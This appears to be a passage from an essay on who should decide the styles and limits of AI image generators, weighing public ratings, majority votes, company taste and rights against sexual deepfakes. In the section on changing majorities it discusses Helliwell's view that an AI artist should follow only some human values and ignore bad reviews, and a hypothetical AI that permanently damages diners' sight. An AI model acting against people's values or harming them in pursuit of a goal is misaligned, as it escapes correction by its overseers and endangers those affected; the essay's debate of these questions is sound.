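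Moral questions about pictures are more mixed. Whether the woman in a sexual picture consented to it is a factual question, but the way to answer it is to ask her. Whether a kind of picture makes viewers treat people worse is also a factual question, and researchers can test it. But philosophers disagree about whether there is a right answer to a question like "Should a generator mock a religion?" Even if there is, most people may not find it, just as most free people in many societies once accepted slavery.

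Agreement about moral words can also hide disagreement about cases. Hume pointed out that everyone praises justice and condemns cruelty because praise and blame are part of what the words mean. People still disagree about which acts are cruel. A company may therefore find that nearly all its users want "harmful" pictures banned, and still learn almost nothing about which pictures to ban. Montréal's residents, for instance, chose inclusivity as a criterion but often had no preference when asked which picture showed more of it.

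The best evidence may come from people who know the subject at first hand. Blind people are more likely than the average rater to know what is wrong with drawing every blind person in a blindfold. That is a reason to give their judgement extra weight on such pictures, but it supports relying on informed judges rather than majority rule.

### Majorities that change their minds

The public may take decades to recognise good art, if it does so at all. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024), the philosopher Alice Helliwell argues that people therefore shouldn't want AI to match human aesthetic values completely. Her argument concerns a future AI that is more intelligent than people. She worked out the steps of the argument in her doctoral thesis, *Art-ificial* (2022).

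Helliwell starts from three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed for safe machines. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn them from people's behaviour. She asks what would happen if a machine built on these principles became an artist. Van Gogh sold little in his lifetime. When Picasso showed *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* to his friends, they were baffled or hostile, and Matisse seems to have thought it was a hoax. A machine that treated such reactions as evidence of failure would switch to something more popular, and people would never get the chance to change their minds.

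The philosopher Martin Peterson distinguishes several versions of the demand that AI share human values. In the strong version, a machine follows the values that people hold at the time. In the weak version, human values take priority whenever they clash with other values. Helliwell thinks both would prevent an AI artist from showing people something new to value. She supports Peterson's moderate version, in which a machine follows only some human values. As a rough guide, she suggests that an AI artist should carry on despite bad reviews and unsold work, but reconsider if people try to switch it off.

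She is more cautious about creativity in general, because people who don't share an AI's values might not notice that it had become creative, or that its ideas were dangerous. In an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#14 Alice Helliwell*, she discusses restaurants where people eat in the dark to concentrate on taste. An AI might try to make this experience more lasting by permanently damaging people's sight.

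Preference training has a similar weakness to Russell's machine, since it makes today's generators produce fewer of the pictures that people dislike at first sight. But examples like Van Gogh's are selective. People remember the few rejected painters whom later generations admired and forget the rest, so rejection is not a sign of hidden merit. Today's generators also have no artistic vision to defend against critics, so somebody at the company has to decide which unpopular pictures to keep. Helliwell's argument is therefore a good reason to preserve variety, but it doesn't show that company staff would choose better than the public.

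Vlaad (2026) describes "bias-prompting", in which an artist deliberately exploits a generator's biases to make work with an aesthetic quality that Vlaad calls misalignment. A public vote might reasonably remove those biases from the default, so such artists would need access to older or less polished models.

### The case for entitlement

The argument for entitlement doesn't require people to be good judges. It has three premises:

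1. Generated pictures shape a visual culture that people share.
2. People should have influence over whatever shapes the culture they share.
3. Ratings give people that influence.

If all three are true, a company that ignores the public's ratings wrongs the public, however good its own taste may be.

**Do the pictures shape a shared culture?** The premise that they do is more convincing for defaults than for single pictures. Many single pictures, such as a birthday card that two people see, have almost no effect on anyone else. But a default repeats across billions of pictures, including ones in adverts and leaflets that people who have never written a prompt also see. The experiment in which very attractive generated faces made participants judge real job candidates more harshly suggests that the effects can go beyond taste. If the premise holds, non-users deserve a say too, though nearly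 all ratings come from users or paid workers.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle a person to influence it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will deeply affect all of them, but none of them should get a vote. Likewise, film directors and magazine editors shape a shared culture without asking the public's permission.

Supporters of the premise can reply that a director has much less power over what other people create than a company that runs an image generator. Guo and colleagues borrow the term "pre-emptive governance" from the political philosopher Seth Lazar. A person can break an ordinary rule and argue about it afterwards, but users can't make a picture that the company has designed its generator not to produce. This reply is strongest if a few generators dominate and favor the same style. If people can easily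 switch to a generator with a different style, the company's position is closer to that of a magazine.

Artists have a different kind of stake, because developers may have trained image generators on their work and then sold a product that competes with them. One vote among millions on the default style wouldn't address either complaint. A right to refuse the use of their work would better address the complaint about training. The complaint about competition is harder to address, because losing income to a new product doesn't usually give someone the right to stop it.

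The weakest premise is that ratings give people influence. Ratings record preferences, which may be a poor guide to people's values. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes a common assumption in AI development that what people prefer a model to do is an instance of what they value. But a patient could choose the more handsome doctor in every pair of pictures and still object to every pictured doctor being handsome. Choosing between two pictures can't express that objection, because it is about the whole set.

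Voting may also give a minority no influence. If the same 60 per cent of voters outvote the same 40 per cent on 100 questions about the default, the minority loses every time, even though everyone has an equal vote. Developers could avoid this by designing the generator to vary its pictures in proportion to the votes.

A vote is the wrong kind of influence for people who appear in the pictures. A woman who finds a fake sexual image of herself needs the power to forbid it, and she may not care how the generator draws anything else.

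Finally, the generator may have shaped the tastes that people express. If users have come to like gloss after years of seeing glossy pictures, their ratings partly reflect the company's earlier choices. They still have a right to a say, just as people keep their vote after watching political adverts. Hume's ideal judges also formed their taste by studying works that others already admired. But a company that helped create a preference can't treat it as independent approval. To find out how firm the preference is, the company would have to show users pictures that its generator seldom makes.

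The argument therefore supports some public influence over defaults. It doesn't show that choosing between pictures is enough.

### The freedom to have a style

An artist doesn't need anyone's permission to paint in an unpopular way, and a company might claim the same freedom. Krea exercised a similar freedom when it trained a model on its own declared taste. If every generator had to follow the same public vote, their images would tend to look alike, and people with unusual tastes would have no generator that suited them.

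In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and Franklin (2024) support a related kind of variety, in which many AI systems serve different purposes under shared standards. These standards promote mutual benefit and limit harm even though people's values differ. Among image generators, this would allow one model that makes gloomy images, another that makes cheerful ones and a third that specialises in medieval manuscripts, provided that none of them made fake sexual images of real people.

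An artist has a stronger claim to this freedom than a company that sells a general tool. A painting expresses the painter's own vision, but few people would take a birthday card that a stranger made with OpenAI's image generator as a statement by OpenAI. A company's claim to self-expression is also weaker if its model learned its style from other people's pictures. And some of the company's choices may reflect concern for its reputation more than its taste, as Guo and colleagues suspect.

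They also compare image generators to editing software, and argue that a program like Photoshop would seem absurd if it restricted which styles people could use. The comparison suggests that a company should be free to choose a style only when the user hasn't specified one. A company that wants more freedom can honestly advertise a narrower product, such as a cartoon generator, so that nobody buys it expecting every style.

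### Fair rules for people who disagree

People will still disagree about what the shared standards should be. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which Helliwell cites, the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argues that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. They don't have to discover the one true moral theory and build it into AI, he argues. He discusses three ways to find such principles.

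One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning rules that people support for different reasons. A religious conservative may support a ban on sexual fakes because they are indecent, and a liberal because the person in them didn't consent. Gabriel suggests human rights as a possible basis for such agreement across cultures.

Another approach uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. If a man wants a sexual picture of a colleague, people who might turn out to be either of them have good reason to choose a ban, because he would lose one picture, while without the ban she could lose her reputation or her job. People who don't know whether their tastes will be common or rare also have good reason to accept a popular default, as long as it is easy to change.

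For questions that neither method settles, Gabriel considers social choice, which includes voting and other ways of combining people's views. Religious satire may be such a question, because a person behind the veil of ignorance could turn out to be a satirist or a devout believer, and it isn't obvious which would lose more.

Gabriel's approach has the advantage of making people justify a rule to those who will lose by it. But a thought experiment doesn't give anyone power. Company staff who imagine what everybody would agree to behind the veil of ignorance still make the decision themselves, and they may imagine that everybody would agree with them. The company therefore needs to consult real people, at least to test whether they accept the principles and the way it applies them.

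### Why a vote suits lighting better than likenesses

Majority rule is easiest to defend for the default look of images. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people want warm light in portraits and 400 want cool light. The generator needs a default for prompts that don't mention light, and warm light disappoints fewer people. The other 400 can type two extra words or change a setting. Both groups also have the same kind of interest at stake, so it is reasonable to count each person equally.

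Suppose the same 1,000 people vote on whether users may make sexual pictures of a colleague without her consent, and 600 vote yes. The colleague is one of the 400 who lose, but she can't protect herself by changing a setting, because somebody else writes the prompt. Counting votes also gives a user's wish for a picture the same weight as her interest in not being in it. Her consent should decide the matter, however large the majority.

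Helliwell suggests that an AI artist should reconsider when people try to switch it off. This suggestion has the same problem when it is applied to pictures of real people, because the user who made the picture doesn't want to switch the AI off and the woman in it has no way to do so.

The line between looks and limits isn't always clear, because a default can also affect people who never use the generator. If most voters prefer pictures in which every good doctor is young and pale, older and darker-skinned doctors may suffer as a result. Letting users change the default doesn't help these doctors, since other people make the pictures and still others see them. A majority therefore has a better claim to choose the lighting in a portrait than who appears in it.

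A majority can also set limits that are too strict. It might vote to ban pictures of two men kissing, or jokes about the country's main religion. Rights therefore have to protect people who make pictures as well as people who appear in them. Guo and colleagues propose distinguishing content that directly harms, targets or endangers people from content that merely departs from the usual ideas of beauty, optimism or order. They accuse companies of confusing moral safety with visual comfort. By their standard, a generator should draw the medic kneeling over a bleeding demonstrator even if the picture is disturbing, but refuse to make a sexual fake even if it looks polished.

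It is harder to say who should decide about stereotypes, because a stereotyped picture targets a group without depicting a real person whose consent could settle the question. A vote of all users might let a large majority decide how to portray a small group. If the group had a veto, someone would have to determine who speaks for it, since its members may disagree as much as other people do. A company could give extra weight to the views of the group's members and publish their disagreements along with its decision, but it would still have to defend that weighting to everyone else.

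Majorities have a legitimate role in setting limits, through the lawmakers they elect. Democratic legislatures passed the American and British laws against sexual deepfakes, which protect each person no matter how many users would want the picture. In the United States, courts can also strike down a law that restricts too much speech. A vote on a company's website has no comparable safeguard unless the company creates one.
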